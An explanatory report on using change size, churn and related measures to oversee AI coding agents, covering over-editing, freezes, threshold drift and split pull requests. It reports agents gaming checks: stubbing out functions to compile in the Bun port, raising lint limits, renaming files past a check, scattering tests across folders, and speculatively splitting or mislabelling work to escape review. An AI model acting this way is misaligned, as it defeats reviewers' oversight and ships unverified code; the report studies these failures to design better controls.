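On average, 11% of the code units in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% for developers. Both averages are low partly because many patches contain a single code unit, and reverting that unit removes the whole fix, so it always counts as needed. Across all patches combined, about 26% of the agents' code units and 33% of the developers' were unneeded.

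Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers on SWE-bench Verified, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more. On DeepSWE, agents and developers left about the same amount of unneeded code on average, and models that solved more tasks tended to leave more.

### What "unneeded" means

A unit is unneeded only relative to the tests. If an agent adds a permission check and no test tries to download another customer's records, reverting the check changes no test result, so the method labels it unneeded.

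To see how much the tests missed, Goel and colleagues had a language model write small scripts that called the changed code with various inputs. They ran the scripts on the full patch, on the patch without the unit, and on the developers' version. Of the 3,559 unneeded agent units they tried, 89% changed the program's behaviour, for instance by raising an error where the original code didn't. Reviewers therefore can't assume these units are harmless.

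In 35% of cases, the developers' version behaved like the agent's full patch, so the unit was doing something the developers had also done but the tests didn't check. In 45%, the developers' version behaved like the patch without the unit, so the agent had probably made a change nobody wanted.

When Goel and colleagues reclassified the first group as needed, agents went from 2.3 percentage points ahead of developers in the average share of needed code to 4.5 points behind. But the design of this stricter test favours developers, because a developer's unit that changes behaviour will normally match the developers' own version, while an agent's unit has to match a solution the agent never saw. When the researchers counted any change in behaviour as needed, agents were 0.8 points ahead. It is therefore unclear from these data whether agents or developers over-edit more.

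Results from Goel and colleagues suggest that size is a poor guide to which code is unnecessary. They checked which of the agents' code units lay outside every function that the developers had changed. Ranking units by the revert-and-retest label placed an outside unit above an inside one 72% of the time. Ranking them by size did so 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

Agents wrote 83% of the 3,987 unneeded code units as part of the fix itself. Debugging steps produced only 154, although the researchers had expected much of the unneeded code to be left over from debugging. Making agents delete their scratch work would therefore remove very little unneeded code.

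### Prompts, training and pruning

The easiest remedy is to ask for smaller edits. Zhu and colleagues planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair. They measured how much more of the function a model changed than that repair required. Adding a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible" cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, where 1 would mean changing the whole function. It also raised the share of repairs that passed the tests by 2.3 percentage points.

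Such requests seem less effective on whole repositories. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified. Successful patches were on average 209% larger than the developers' patches for systems explicitly instructed to keep changes small, and 191% larger for systems without such instructions. But the two groups contain different systems, and perhaps designers add the instruction to the ones that write too much. Zhu and colleagues tested the wording more fairly by giving the same models both prompts, but only on easy bugs in short functions.

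Zhu and colleagues also trained small models with an explicit penalty on edit size. A repair that failed the tests scored −0.2. One that passed scored

$$r = 0.1 - e$$

where $e$ is the excess over the known minimal repair. A correct repair with an excess of 0.35 scores −0.25, which is worse than failing. The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion parameters, tested on kinds of bug that weren't in its training data.

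| Reward during training | Repairs that passed | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 |
| Correctness and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 |

The penalty made repairs much smaller without making them less likely to pass. The effect carried over to real Java bugs, where the same model changed 35 tokens (words or symbols of code) per repair instead of 52, and its success rate fell only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.0%.

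This is the best evidence in favour of penalising size, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Each training bug had a known small repair, so the penalty applied only to changes beyond the size of that repair and didn't discourage necessary ones. A request for a new feature has no known minimal solution to measure against. Because every planted bug needed only a small repair, shrinking edits also pushed the model towards correct answers. The study doesn't show how the penalty would affect a model that sometimes has to write 500 lines. The study also used only tests to judge correctness, so leaving out untested error handling would not have lowered the model's reward.

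Another approach is to shorten the patch after the agent has written it. Luo and colleagues trained a separate model, RECAP, to do this and applied it to the patches of four repair systems. The average patch went from 242% larger than the developers' to 4% larger, while the number of solved tasks stayed the same or rose in almost every setting. When a stronger general-purpose model did the shortening instead, each system solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks. It is a little worrying that RECAP's patches added about 40% fewer net lines (additions minus deletions) than the developers' patches. More elegant code may explain part of the difference, but the patches may also lack code that the benchmark doesn't test.

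Goel and colleagues tried two ways of removing unneeded code from SWE-bench patches. In the first, they asked a model, usually the one that wrote the patch, to justify every block and remove those it couldn't. This removed 36% of the unneeded code units, and 66% of the units it removed were unneeded. The removals broke 1.8% of patches. In the second, a program reverted each unit in turn and restored it only if the agent's own tests or the project's existing tests failed. This removed 67% of the unneeded units, but only 46% of the units it removed were unneeded.

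After this automatic pruning, 89% of the 2,495 eligible patches still solved their tasks. That figure overstates how safe the pruning is, because the program never removed a patch's only code unit and so couldn't alter the code in 1,468 of these patches. All the failures must have come from the other 1,027, so pruning broke about a quarter of the patches it could have changed. Most of the code it wrongly removed did something that neither set of tests checked.

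### What a line penalty would discourage

A penalty on every changed line would probably lead an agent to drop its own tests first. Goel and colleagues found that reverting a block of test code made no difference to the task's result in 99.8% of cases on SWE-bench Verified. An agent trained on such tasks would avoid a penalty of λ for every line of tests it left out, with almost no effect on its results. Yet these tests caught more planted bugs than the existing ones did. The agent would probably drop documentation next. The penalty would also discourage repeated refactoring, even at stages of a project that call for it. If it applied to each pull request separately, the agent might reduce the penalty by splitting its work.

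Leaving tests and documentation out of the count would remove the worst of these incentives. Where a minimal repair is known, penalising only the excess over it, as Zhu and colleagues did, would also protect necessary changes. Neither adjustment helps with the deleted permission check, which would still carry the lowest penalty of the available edits.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high value on an impact measure could prompt the agent to ask a person for feedback, instead of lowering its reward. A coding agent that expected to change 20 lines but is changing 500 could stop and explain why before going on. If the larger change is justified, the person can approve it, and the agent has no reason to leave out tests to keep the line count down.

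## Thresholds that depend on the stage of work

A 400-line edit is routine in a new project but unusual the week before a release, so a single size threshold will sometimes be too strict and sometimes too lax. A team could vary the threshold with the stage of work, but "stage" can mean the point in the product's release cycle, the age of the project, or an agent's progress within one task.

These invented figures show how the release cycle might affect the 400-line edit:

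| Stage | Share of edits shorter than 400 lines |
|---|---|
| First month of construction | 60% |
| Ordinary feature work | 88% |
| Last week before a release | 99% |

Early on, developers add whole files at a time, which would also raise M7, the ratio of churned to deleted lines. Just before a release, they mostly merge small fixes. A team that flags the largest 5% of edits at each stage could therefore flag an edit in the last week before a release that it would have passed earlier. That edit might still be good, such as a fix for a bug that destroys users' data. Nobody seems to have measured these percentiles for agents. The study by Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divides each repository's period of agent use into quarters, rather than dividing its work by release stage.

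### Code freezes

Many companies handle risky periods with a code freeze. In a traditional freeze, the team sets aside a copy of the code for release and accepts only fixes to it. Meta's version is a short pause during which changes wait to land. Abreu and colleagues say Meta pauses around Black Friday because fewer engineers are available to deal with an outage and more people are using its products.

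Neither reason makes a change more likely to fail. They make a failure more expensive. Suppose a change has probability $p$ of causing an outage, which would cost $L_{\text{now}}$ today and $L_{\text{later}}$ next week, and delaying the change costs $D$. If waiting doesn't alter $p$, the team should hold the change back when

$$p > \frac{D}{L_{\text{now}} - L_{\text{later}}}$$

Suppose a delay loses two hours of an engineer's time. If an outage during a big sale would lose 4,000 more hours than one next week, the team should hold back any change with an outage risk above 0.05%. If an outage on an ordinary weekend would lose only 200 more hours than one next week, the threshold is 1%. A change with a 0.2% risk should wait during the sale but not at the weekend.

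Meta's release team originally decided what to freeze, but when the company grew too large for that, individual engineers took over the decision. Experts then listed risky parts of the codebase, and Meta froze every change that touched them. The lists needed constant updating and led Meta to freeze harmless changes, such as an edited comment in a risky file. Meta replaced the lists with a logistic regression that has about a dozen predictors. One is the number of added and deleted lines relative to the size of the file, which is close to relative churn. Others include the number of files changed and whether the file had been involved in an earlier outage.

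The model ranks diffs by risk. Meta holds back the riskiest 5% at weekends, 10% at an intermediate level, and 50% in periods such as Black Friday. Developers can wait for the freeze to end or ask a manager for an exception.

Abreu and colleagues tested whether language models could do better, using 181,052 diffs and 305 diffs that had caused severe outages. The table shows the share of outage-causing diffs that each model would have held back.

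| Model | Holding 5% | Holding 10% | Holding 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, trained on risk | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, trained on risk | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

StarBERT is a general-purpose language model for Meta's internal documents and code. The other two are versions of Meta's CodeLlama, and both did worse than the regression until they were trained on examples of risky and safe diffs. The smaller one did best, probably because its earlier training also included Meta's past diffs, while the larger one's included only code and text. The smaller one also did better than the regression in a second part of the company.

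At the strictest setting, the best model would have let through about 90,500 diffs, of which about 35 caused outages. That is one in 2,600, compared with one in 600 for all diffs. So Meta could allow half of its normal work during a freeze and still hold back nearly nine in ten of the diffs that cause severe outages.

However, the test data run from July to early October 2023, so they don't include Black Friday, and people may submit different kinds of changes during a freeze, such as urgent repairs. Unless someone finds the fault in the meantime, holding a diff only delays the outage until Monday. More engineers are at work then, but they also have a backlog of newly landed changes to search through.

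Abreu and colleagues call this looser policy a "code chill". Meta has since made risk scores part of everyday review through RADAR's thresholds. But Prime Video still used blanket freezes when Kurup and colleagues did their study, stopping all deployments during big live broadcasts. Teams can also avoid a freeze by separating merging from release. Developers can keep merging code if it first reaches only volunteers or a small share of users, or stays switched off until after the busy period.

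### How predictors age

A project's age also affects thresholds, because the link between a measure and defects can change over the years. McIntosh and Kamei (2018), in *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?*, examined 37,524 changes to two fast-growing projects, the Qt toolkit and the cloud platform OpenStack. They divided each project's history into periods of three or six months, trained a risk model on each period and tested it on later ones. The models were considerably less accurate a year after training. The importance of size, experience and other measures also rose and fell between periods, so a model trained on one period could greatly overestimate or underestimate how much a measure would matter in the next.

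Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2020), in *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, repeated the OpenStack half of the study after checking its 1,880 bug reports by hand. About 29% of the reports weren't bugs at all. Another 11% were bugs with an outside cause, such as a change in someone else's library, so no change in OpenStack had introduced them. Removing the bugs with outside causes altered the results for three-month models:

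| | Original data | Outside causes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost after a year (points of area under the curve) | 3 to 34 | 8 to 19 |
| Size's share of the model's explanatory power | 3% to 37% | 20% to 49% |

Size therefore mattered more, and more consistently, than the original data suggested. Its share still varied a lot, from 31% in one quarter to 49% in the next. Scatter varied even more, from 0% to 39%.

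The loss of accuracy is probably exaggerated because it comes from comparing a model's score after a year with its score on the quarter that supplied its training data, and models usually do best on the changes they learned from. Testing an old model and a new one on the same quarter is fairer. In Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues' results, a year-old model scored between 2 and 11 points below one trained on the quarter just before the test. In the last three quarters, the gap was only 2 points.

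This may partly explain why another replication found no ageing. Jahanshahi, Jothimani and colleagues (2021), in *Does chronology matter in JIT defect prediction?*, studied Mozilla, PostgreSQL and two Eclipse projects, and concluded that predictive power did not change with time. They never scored a model on its own training period, but they also used a different learning algorithm and different projects, so the method of comparison may not fully explain the result. They did agree that the importance of the measures fluctuates, and they recommended constant retraining with extra weight on recent changes.

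McIntosh and Kamei advise retraining on data from the last three months. For longer-term decisions, such as where to spend money on quality, they recommend at least six months of data, because a single quarter can be unrepresentative.

Labels for recent changes arrive late, which Hesamolhokama and colleagues list among the main practical problems in predicting defects as commits come in. A change merged last week has no known bugs because nobody has had time to find them. If the newest changes come mostly from agents, a model retrained on them may rate agents' code as safe only because it is new. Leaving out the last few months of data avoids this, but the model is then more out of date when the team uses it.

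A ranking by lines added avoids part of the problem because it never needs retraining. But the team still has to choose a cutoff for flagging, which can go out of date too.

### When the threshold rises with the edits

Teams usually keep a cut-off current by setting it at a percentile of recent changes, as Meta does with its freeze levels. This goes wrong if agents make all changes larger, because if every edit becomes $k$ times as long, every percentile of edit length also grows by a factor of $k$.

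Suppose a team flags the longest 10% of its edits for closer review, initially those over 400 lines. Then agents take over most of the work and edits become 2.5 times as long, but reviewers can't read any more lines than before. When the team recalculates the percentile, the cut-off becomes 1,000 lines. The team still flags 10% of edits, so its reports look unchanged, but a 900-line edit no longer gets closer review. In the earlier model of an invented agent, the risk of a defect at the cut-off rises from 30% to 48%.

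If only the agents' edits grow, a percentile threshold calculated across agents and people also stops flagging people's large edits. A separate percentile for each agent is no better, because an agent whose edits are nearly always 2,000 lines would rarely exceed its own threshold.

A team can avoid the drift by comparing new edits with a fixed period, such as the year before it adopted agents. The share of edits flagged will then rise as edits grow. This gives reviewers more work, but it also shows the team that edits are growing, so it can decide whether to raise the cut-off, hire reviewers or ask for smaller changes. A percentile of recent edits is still useful for deciding what to read first each day.

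A fixed reference period eventually needs replacing, for instance when a project moves from construction to maintenance. Someone should choose the new period and record the decision, rather than letting the period update automatically with last month's edits.

### Editing after the work is done

Within a single task, an overseer needs to know whether an agent's edits are still improving the code. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked five models to refactor code that was already fairly clean. The code consisted of 50 short Java algorithms and 10 larger student programs with high grades, and each run had ten turns. Measures of quality such as complexity and technical debt levelled off after the first turn. Yet the models left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 turns, and the dependencies between classes kept growing.

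The two main churn signals in the study divide a run at the first turn with no edit, $t^*$:

$$S_1 = \sum_{t=1}^{t^*} \frac{\Delta l_t}{l_0} \qquad S_2 = \sum_{t=t^*+1}^{10} \frac{\Delta l_t}{l_0}$$

Here $\Delta l_t$ is the number of lines added, deleted or edited in turn $t$, and $l_0$ is the length of the original code. If an agent never stops, $t^*$ is 10. If an agent working on a 100-line file changes 90 lines, then 40, then none, then 60, and makes no edits after that, $S_1$ is 1.3 and $S_2$ is 0.6.

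A third signal, $S_3$, is the share of turns in which the agent edited the code among those in which it said that no more changes were needed. These are the averages for four of the models on the short algorithms:

| Model | First turn with no edit | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | $S_1 + S_2$ | $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 16.1 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 8.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 | 36% |
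| GPT-5.5 | near 10 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 9.9 | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | never stopped | 31.0 | 0 | 31.0 | 16% |

GPT-5.4 changed 31 times as many lines as the original files contained. It has the best possible $S_2$ only because it never stopped, which left no period after stopping to measure. Opus stopped earliest but had the highest $S_2$, partly because it had the most turns left to start again in. A team that used $S_2$ alone would rank the two the wrong way round. The sum is a better guide to how much they rewrote.

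Some of the contradictions in $S_3$ may not be real. Jiang and colleagues used a keyword search to find turns where the agent claimed to be finished, then checked the search against the turns with no edits. About 167 of the roughly 600 turns the search flagged did contain edits. Those turns count as search errors in that check but as contradictions by the agent in $S_3$. $S_3$ might also include turns where the agent makes one last fix and then says the code needs nothing more, which is not a contradiction.

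Late churn should be more informative than early churn. Early in a task, a high line count may only mean that the task is big, and it is hard to tell which lines are unnecessary. Once the tests pass and quality has levelled off, further edits have little left to improve, but each can still break something. The final diff can hide late churn, so the team needs a record of every turn to see it.

There is little direct evidence that late churn predicts bugs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found only a weak link between later fixes and the number of lines changed after the first push, and some of those changes were presumably corrections reviewers had requested. Late edits deserve attention mainly when no failed test, new requirement or review comment explains them.

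In the refactoring study, Jiang and colleagues simulated a novice user who could only request more refactoring, which gave the agents a reason to keep editing. They call this user semi-adversarial. The study shows that models give in to repeated requests, but it doesn't show that they would keep editing if left alone. A useful comparison would be a user who asks once and tells the agent to continue only if it sees something worth changing.

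When the simulated user gave realistic, specific directions like those of an experienced developer, the agents changed even more before stopping. But carrying out a specific instruction is harder to criticise than responding to a vague one. A script that keeps prompting an agent to improve the code is closer to the novice in the experiment, and the simplest fix is to give the script a clear stopping condition.

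### The Bun port

In May 2026, the developer Jarred Sumner used loops of this kind to produce a change that no size limit would allow. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, consisted of about 535,000 lines in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated it into another language, Rust, in 11 days, with up to about 64 copies working at once. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so his account isn't neutral, but it describes in detail what went wrong.

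Research on change size doesn't establish how risky such an edit is. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues excluded changes of at least 10,000 lines or 100 files because they considered such changes unlikely to have introduced bugs. The Bun port is about a hundred times that line limit. Reviewers already knew the change was enormous, so a flag would give them no new information.

The translation had to rely on other checks. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so both versions could run the same tests, which make more than a million checks on each operating system. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and confirmed by hand that they were running. Claude translated three Zig files as a trial before translating all 1,448. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change, seeing only the diff and not the author's reasoning. Sumner also read much of the new code alongside the original.

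These checks needed supervision too. When told to make the code compile, Claude began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. Sumner then changed the reviewers' instructions so that they rejected such workarounds.

The port passed every test but introduced 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed. In one, an important function call sat inside a check that Rust removes from release builds, so the program worked in development and failed for users. In another, Claude had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used a larger number, and big projects ran out of room for file names. Each fault involved only a line or two. After the merge, the port went into a preview version before any numbered release, and the team ran 11 rounds of security review and started continuous testing with random inputs.

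Nineteen regressions in a million lines is a very low rate, but people may find more. The task was unusually easy to check, since the right behaviour was whatever the old version did. A million lines of new features would have no old version to compare with, and the same agents might write both the code and its tests.

Change size can still be useful during a planned rewrite if the team compares it with the size they expect from the plan. A translated file three times as long as its original is worth reviewing. So is any edit to the tests, even of one line, because a port shouldn't need to change them.

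### Who declares the stage?

Exceptions for planned rewrites create a loophole if an agent can label its own work, because it can then choose its own threshold. With the invented percentiles from the start of this section, a 400-line edit the week before a release is longer than 99% of its peers. If the agent labels it "initial construction of a new module", it is longer than only 60%. If training rewards the agent for getting changes merged, it may learn that some descriptions get through more often, without intending to deceive anyone.

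The stage should therefore be determined by a record the agent can't edit. The release calendar and the date of the first commit are easy to use, but they must be stored outside the files the agent controls. For a rewrite, a person can approve a plan that names the files involved, the tests that must stay the same and the date the exception ends. Edits outside the plan then face the normal threshold. Meta's exceptions to a freeze work similarly, because a manager has to accept the developer's reason.

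The end of a task is harder to mark reliably. If a team penalises edits made after an agent says it has finished, the agent can avoid the penalty by never saying so. Measuring from the first turn with no edit has the same weakness, as GPT-5.4's $S_2$ of zero shows. The first time all the required tests pass is a better marker, because the surrounding program can record it without relying on the agent's report. But the agent must not be able to change those tests, and they have to cover enough of the task that passing them is good evidence the work is done. In the Bun port, for example, the empty functions would have met the goal of compiling without implementing anything.

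## Splitting a change to stay under a limit

Suppose a team blocks any pull request over 400 lines, and an agent has written 1,200 lines that add product search to an online shop. The limit blocks the change as one pull request but allows it as four pull requests of 300 lines, even though the codebase ends up the same.

Splitting a change doesn't reduce its total risk either. The earlier model of human changes combined a fixed risk of misunderstanding the task with a small risk per line. Extrapolated to a 1,200-line change, it gives about a 92% chance of at least one defect. If the change is split into four 300-line parts, each part has about a 49% chance, but the chance that at least one of them is defective is still about 92% if they share one risk of misunderstanding, or 93% if each can be misunderstood separately. A risk score based on the size of each pull request would fall by almost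 half, but the code would be safer only if the split helped people find the defects.

A split can also hide how the parts depend on each other. Part 3 may work only because part 1 changed how the shop stores prices. One large diff shows both edits, but a reviewer who sees only part 3 has to learn about the connection some other way.

Some tools keep that record. GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* describes a 1,721-line search feature divided into four layers: product data, a search service, a chat assistant that calls the service, and the display. Each pull request in the stack builds on the one below it, and automated checks run on every layer. If someone changes the bottom layer after a review, GitHub blocks the merge until the layers above include the change.

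### Parts that stand alone

Anastasov, in *Small Batches Still Matter When Agents Write The Code*, gives two reasons for small changes: people can understand each one, and they can quickly undo it if something breaks. A size limit is meant to produce parts like that. These questions help to tell them from parts that merely satisfy the rule:

| Question | Useful split | Split that only satisfies the rule |
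|---|---|---|
| Does the program run after each part? | Yes | Perhaps only after the last |
| What is this part for? | It has a purpose of its own | "Part 3 of 4" |
| Do its tests come with it? | Yes | They may arrive in a later part |
| Can the team revert the newest part and keep the rest? | Yes | The rest may stop working |
| Where would the boundaries be if the limit doubled? | Mostly in the same places | Somewhere else |

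Whether the code still runs after each commit is the easiest question to automate, but it is a poor test by itself. In their study of RucTangle, Jiang and colleagues also split 131 agent patches mechanically, making one commit for each block of changed lines. The project's tests still loaded after every commit in 62.6% of cases, so most of these arbitrary splits passed.

Running the tests at every step distinguishes the two kinds of split much better. With the mechanical split, an average of 32.4% of the tests that passed at the end had broken at some point, compared with 1.7% for RucTangle, which groups edits by purpose. The mechanical split also produced more than three times as many commits but didn't spread the working features more evenly among them. On average, 61% of the newly passing tests depended on a single commit, compared with 55% for RucTangle.

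There is a little evidence that splitting helps reviewers. Rig Research's *PR shape* (2026) describes a project that blocks pull requests over 500 lines or 20 files unless they carry an exemption label. An AI reviewer approved a labeled 554-line change without commenting on the code. When the project resubmitted the work as two pull requests of 320 and 184 lines, the reviewer found three problems. One was serious because the new code would have missed the case it was written to catch.

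The other two problems were a test file in the wrong folder and a missing reference to a task record. Every pull request in the project needs this reference, but splitting a change also requires an extra task record for the first part, so the split may have contributed to the omission. This is a single comparison, and the AI reviewer might have found more problems on a second reading of the original.

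Some changes don't divide well. *The software industry* (apenwarr, 2026) describes a 12,000-line feature for setting spending limits on AI models. It had three parts, which assigned limits, estimated prices and enforced the limits, and none was useful alone. apenwarr, who runs the software company Tailscale, built all three together because work on each one changed the others, and only afterwards divided them into patches of roughly 4,000 lines. Twenty-four patches of 500 lines would have met a common size rule, but reviewers would have had to regain the context for each one.

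A size limit needs exceptions. Rig Research reserves its exemption label for work such as database migrations, generated code and mechanical renames, and requires a one-line reason. It found that people had used the label for ordinary features that could have been split cleanly, so exceptions also need checking.

### Fragments that nobody planned

Work can arrive in pieces without anyone trying to avoid a limit. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) reports 440,295 commits in 24,014 merged agent pull requests and 23,242 commits in 5,081 human ones. These average about 18 and 5 commits per pull request, which suggests that agents break their work into far more pieces.

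The typical agent pull request, however, has fewer commits than the typical human one. Pham and Ghaleb, using closed pull requests from the same public dataset, found a median of 1 commit for agents and 2 for humans. Ogenrwot and Businge also report that human pull requests often have more commits. Their effect size of 0.54 means that, in a randomly chosen pair of one human and one agent pull request, the human one is 54 percentage points more likely to have more commits than to have fewer.

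A few pull requests with very many commits could explain the agents' high mean. If 95% of the agents' pull requests had two commits each, the other 5% would need to average about 330, which is so many that a counting problem seems possible. Ogenrwot and Businge took the agents' commits from the dataset but collected the human commits from GitHub themselves, so the two counts may not be fully comparable.

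A limit on lines per commit would treat agents and people differently. Typical pull requests from both are about 90 lines long. If an agent puts 90 lines in one commit and a person splits 90 lines evenly between two commits, a limit of 60 lines per commit would block only the agent's change. An agent that commits after every attempt would also stay under the limit. In a small sample by Khosravani and Mockus, 34% of commits by the agent OpenHands added more than 100 lines, compared with 24% of human commits. That is about 14 commits in each group, too few to tell whether the groups differ. A team can avoid the problem by measuring the final diff of the whole pull request.

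People also divide the work before an agent starts. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) describes two prominent developers who deliberately give agents tasks small enough to review. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) recommends the same, after finding that nearly 40% of the agent pull requests it studied combined several tasks and that "too large" was one of the top three reasons for rejection. Anastasov suggests writing a plan and starting a new agent session for each change. Four 300-line pull requests may therefore come from four sessions that had no information about a size limit.

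### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, and each applies to size limits:

| Variant | What goes wrong | With a size limit |
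|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is only partly related to the goal | Some short changes are risky anyway |
| Extremal | The relationship breaks down at unusual values | Under a 20-line limit, most short changes are fragments of features instead of small fixes |
| Causal | Changing the measure doesn't change the goal | A hard task stays hard after someone divides it |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the measure | Someone shapes changes to avoid review |

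Only the adversarial variant requires anyone to work against the team. The regressional variant is the ordinary imprecision of a size flag, and it is present even if nobody reacts to the limit. The causal variant matters most for the four-part search feature. Past data may show that 300-line changes are safer than 1,200-line changes, but most of the smaller changes were complete in themselves, and a quarter of a larger change may behave differently.

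### Contracts and cash deposits

Many governments set similar thresholds in procurement, with less oversight for contracts below a certain value. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a reform that let officials choose who could bid on contracts below new thresholds. After the reform, contracts for construction and services bunched just below those thresholds, and contracts for goods did so to a lesser degree.

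*Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) reports that US federal contracts bunch in the same way. Yet contracts that received more scrutiny turned out worse, and the extra rules discouraged some purchases altogether. So bunching shows that people respond to a threshold, but doesn't by itself show that the response does harm.

A team can check whether its own pull requests bunch just below the limit. Suppose that before a 400-line limit took effect, 30 pull requests a month had 351 to 400 lines and 25 had 401 to 450. If the numbers afterwards are 60 and 2, people or agents are probably fitting their work to the limit. This check would reveal an agent that splits 1,200 lines into three parts of 400, but not one that splits them into four parts of 300, which are well below the limit. The team would also need to check whether the number of pull requests per task has risen.

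US banks must report cash transactions over $10,000, and Federal Criminal Defense Advocates' *31 U.S. Code § 5324* defines "structuring" as breaking up a large transaction to avoid the report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids doing this "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, a 1994 amendment removed the need to prove that the person acted willfully, but prosecutors must still prove that purpose.

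Someone who splits $27,000 into three deposits of $9,000 to avoid a report is breaking the law, even though the bank records could look identical to those of a shopkeeper who lawfully deposits $9,000 of takings every evening.

A software team would struggle to apply a rule based on why a change was split. An agent's explanation for the split may be inaccurate, and the person who assigned the work may have made the split. The team can instead check whether each part runs, has its own purpose and can be reverted. Parts that fail those checks need more work, whatever the reason for the split.

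### Do agents split work to pass a limit?

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether coding agents split pull requests to stay under a size limit. Some related reports support the prediction that they will.

The closest reports concern limits on files and folders. Agents Playbook's *File-size Budget*, a guide by an unnamed author, lists problems seen in real projects that cap the length of each file. One agent split `dashboard.tsx` into `dashboard.tsx` and `dashboard-2.tsx`, which the guide calls worse than the original. Another renamed a file so that the check no longer tracked it. The guide doesn't report how often these problems occurred.

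In a forum post titled *I Couldn't Resist Sharing This Hilarious Refactoring Saga*, a developer describes asking agents to fix warnings about long files and overfull folders. Two models, Composer 2 and GPT-5.1-High, raised the limits instead. After the developer forbade that, Composer 2 scattered the tests across folders with names such as "Alpha" and "Beta". That reduces the number of files in each folder but makes the tests harder to find.

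These are anecdotes, but they fit a general pattern called specification gaming. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes it as satisfying the check rather than the property the check stands for. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) documents a related habit, in which an agent considers an option that meets a requirement and then settles for one that doesn't. In one case the agent described its choice in its reasoning as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". If an agent's training rewards merged pull requests and a size check blocks the merge, splitting the change is an easy way to get the reward.

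The prediction may be wrong if an agent doesn't know about the limit, or if its instructions describe how to split well. A direct test would give agents the same large tasks with no limit, with a limit alone, and with a limit plus advice on splitting. Researchers could then compare how many pull requests the agents opened and how many of the parts worked without the others.

### Adding the parts up

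A team can respond by adding up related changes over a moving window. For a group $g$, which could be a task, an agent or a component, the total on day $t$ over the last seven days is

$$W_g(t) = \sum_{i \in g,\; t-7 < t_i \le t} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the size of pull request $i$ and $t_i$ is the day it arrived. The component version is close to churn as Nagappan and Ball measured it, over a much shorter period.

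In this invented week, every pull request is under the 400-line limit. The team flags any pull request that pushes a total above 800 lines or arrives when that total is already above 800.

| Day | Pull request | Agent | Component | Lines | Totals over 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search, part 1 | A | Catalogue | 300 | |
| 2 | Search, part 2 | A | Catalogue | 300 | |
| 2 | Translated menus | A | Website | 280 | Agent A: 880 |
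| 3 | Search, part 3 | B | Catalogue | 300 | Search task: 900; catalogue: 900 |
| 4 | Search, part 4 | B | Website | 300 | Search task: 1,200 |
| 5 | Function rename | C | Website | 350 | Website: 930 |
| 5 | Crash fix | A | Payments | 60 | Agent A: 940 |

The three kinds of total flag five of the seven pull requests. The team wanted to find two of these, parts 3 and 4 of the search feature. The other three, the menus, the rename and the crash fix, are false alarms caused by unrelated work that shared an agent or a component.

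The task total does best here, with no false alarms, but it needs reliable task labels. If someone opens a separate task for each part, no task total gets above 350. The agent total is the least useful. It flags a 60-line crash fix because agent A has already changed many other lines, and it never flags agent B, which wrote half of the search feature.

The length of the window also matters. If the four parts arrive four days apart, a seven-day window contains at most two of them, a total of 600 lines. A four-week window would contain all four, but a component that receives 250 lines of ordinary work a week would reach 1,000 lines in that window without any splitting. The team would have to raise the threshold or accept an alarm on nearly every change.

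Because a windowed total raises so many false alarms, it works better as a flag than as a limit. Blocking the crash fix because of Tuesday's menu changes would do more harm than good. When a total is flagged, a reviewer should also look at the related changes together, since the four parts of the search feature may be a good way to split it.

### Change bursts

Line totals still give an agent or a person a number to stay under, and counting repeated changes avoids that particular target. In 2010, Nagappan and colleagues defined a change burst using two settings. The gap size is the largest distance allowed between consecutive changes, measured in builds (one per working day at Windows), and the burst size is the smallest number of changes needed to form a burst. If both are 3 and a component changes in builds 1, 2, 4, 9 and 10, the changes in builds 1, 2 and 4 form a burst. The changes in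 builds 9 and 10 are too far from the others to join that burst and too few to form their own.

They used the number, length and timing of bursts, along with related measures, to predict which components would have defects after release:

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Windows Vista | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| Windows Server 2003 | 74.4% | 88.0% |
| Eclipse | 67.0% | 51.0% |

On Vista, earlier predictions from churn had a precision of 78.6% and a recall of 79.9%. The new model also included each component's total churn and number of developers, so the gain doesn't come from bursts alone. The researchers tried 100 combinations of gap and burst size on Vista and reported the best, though at other settings precision was still almost always higher than with earlier methods.

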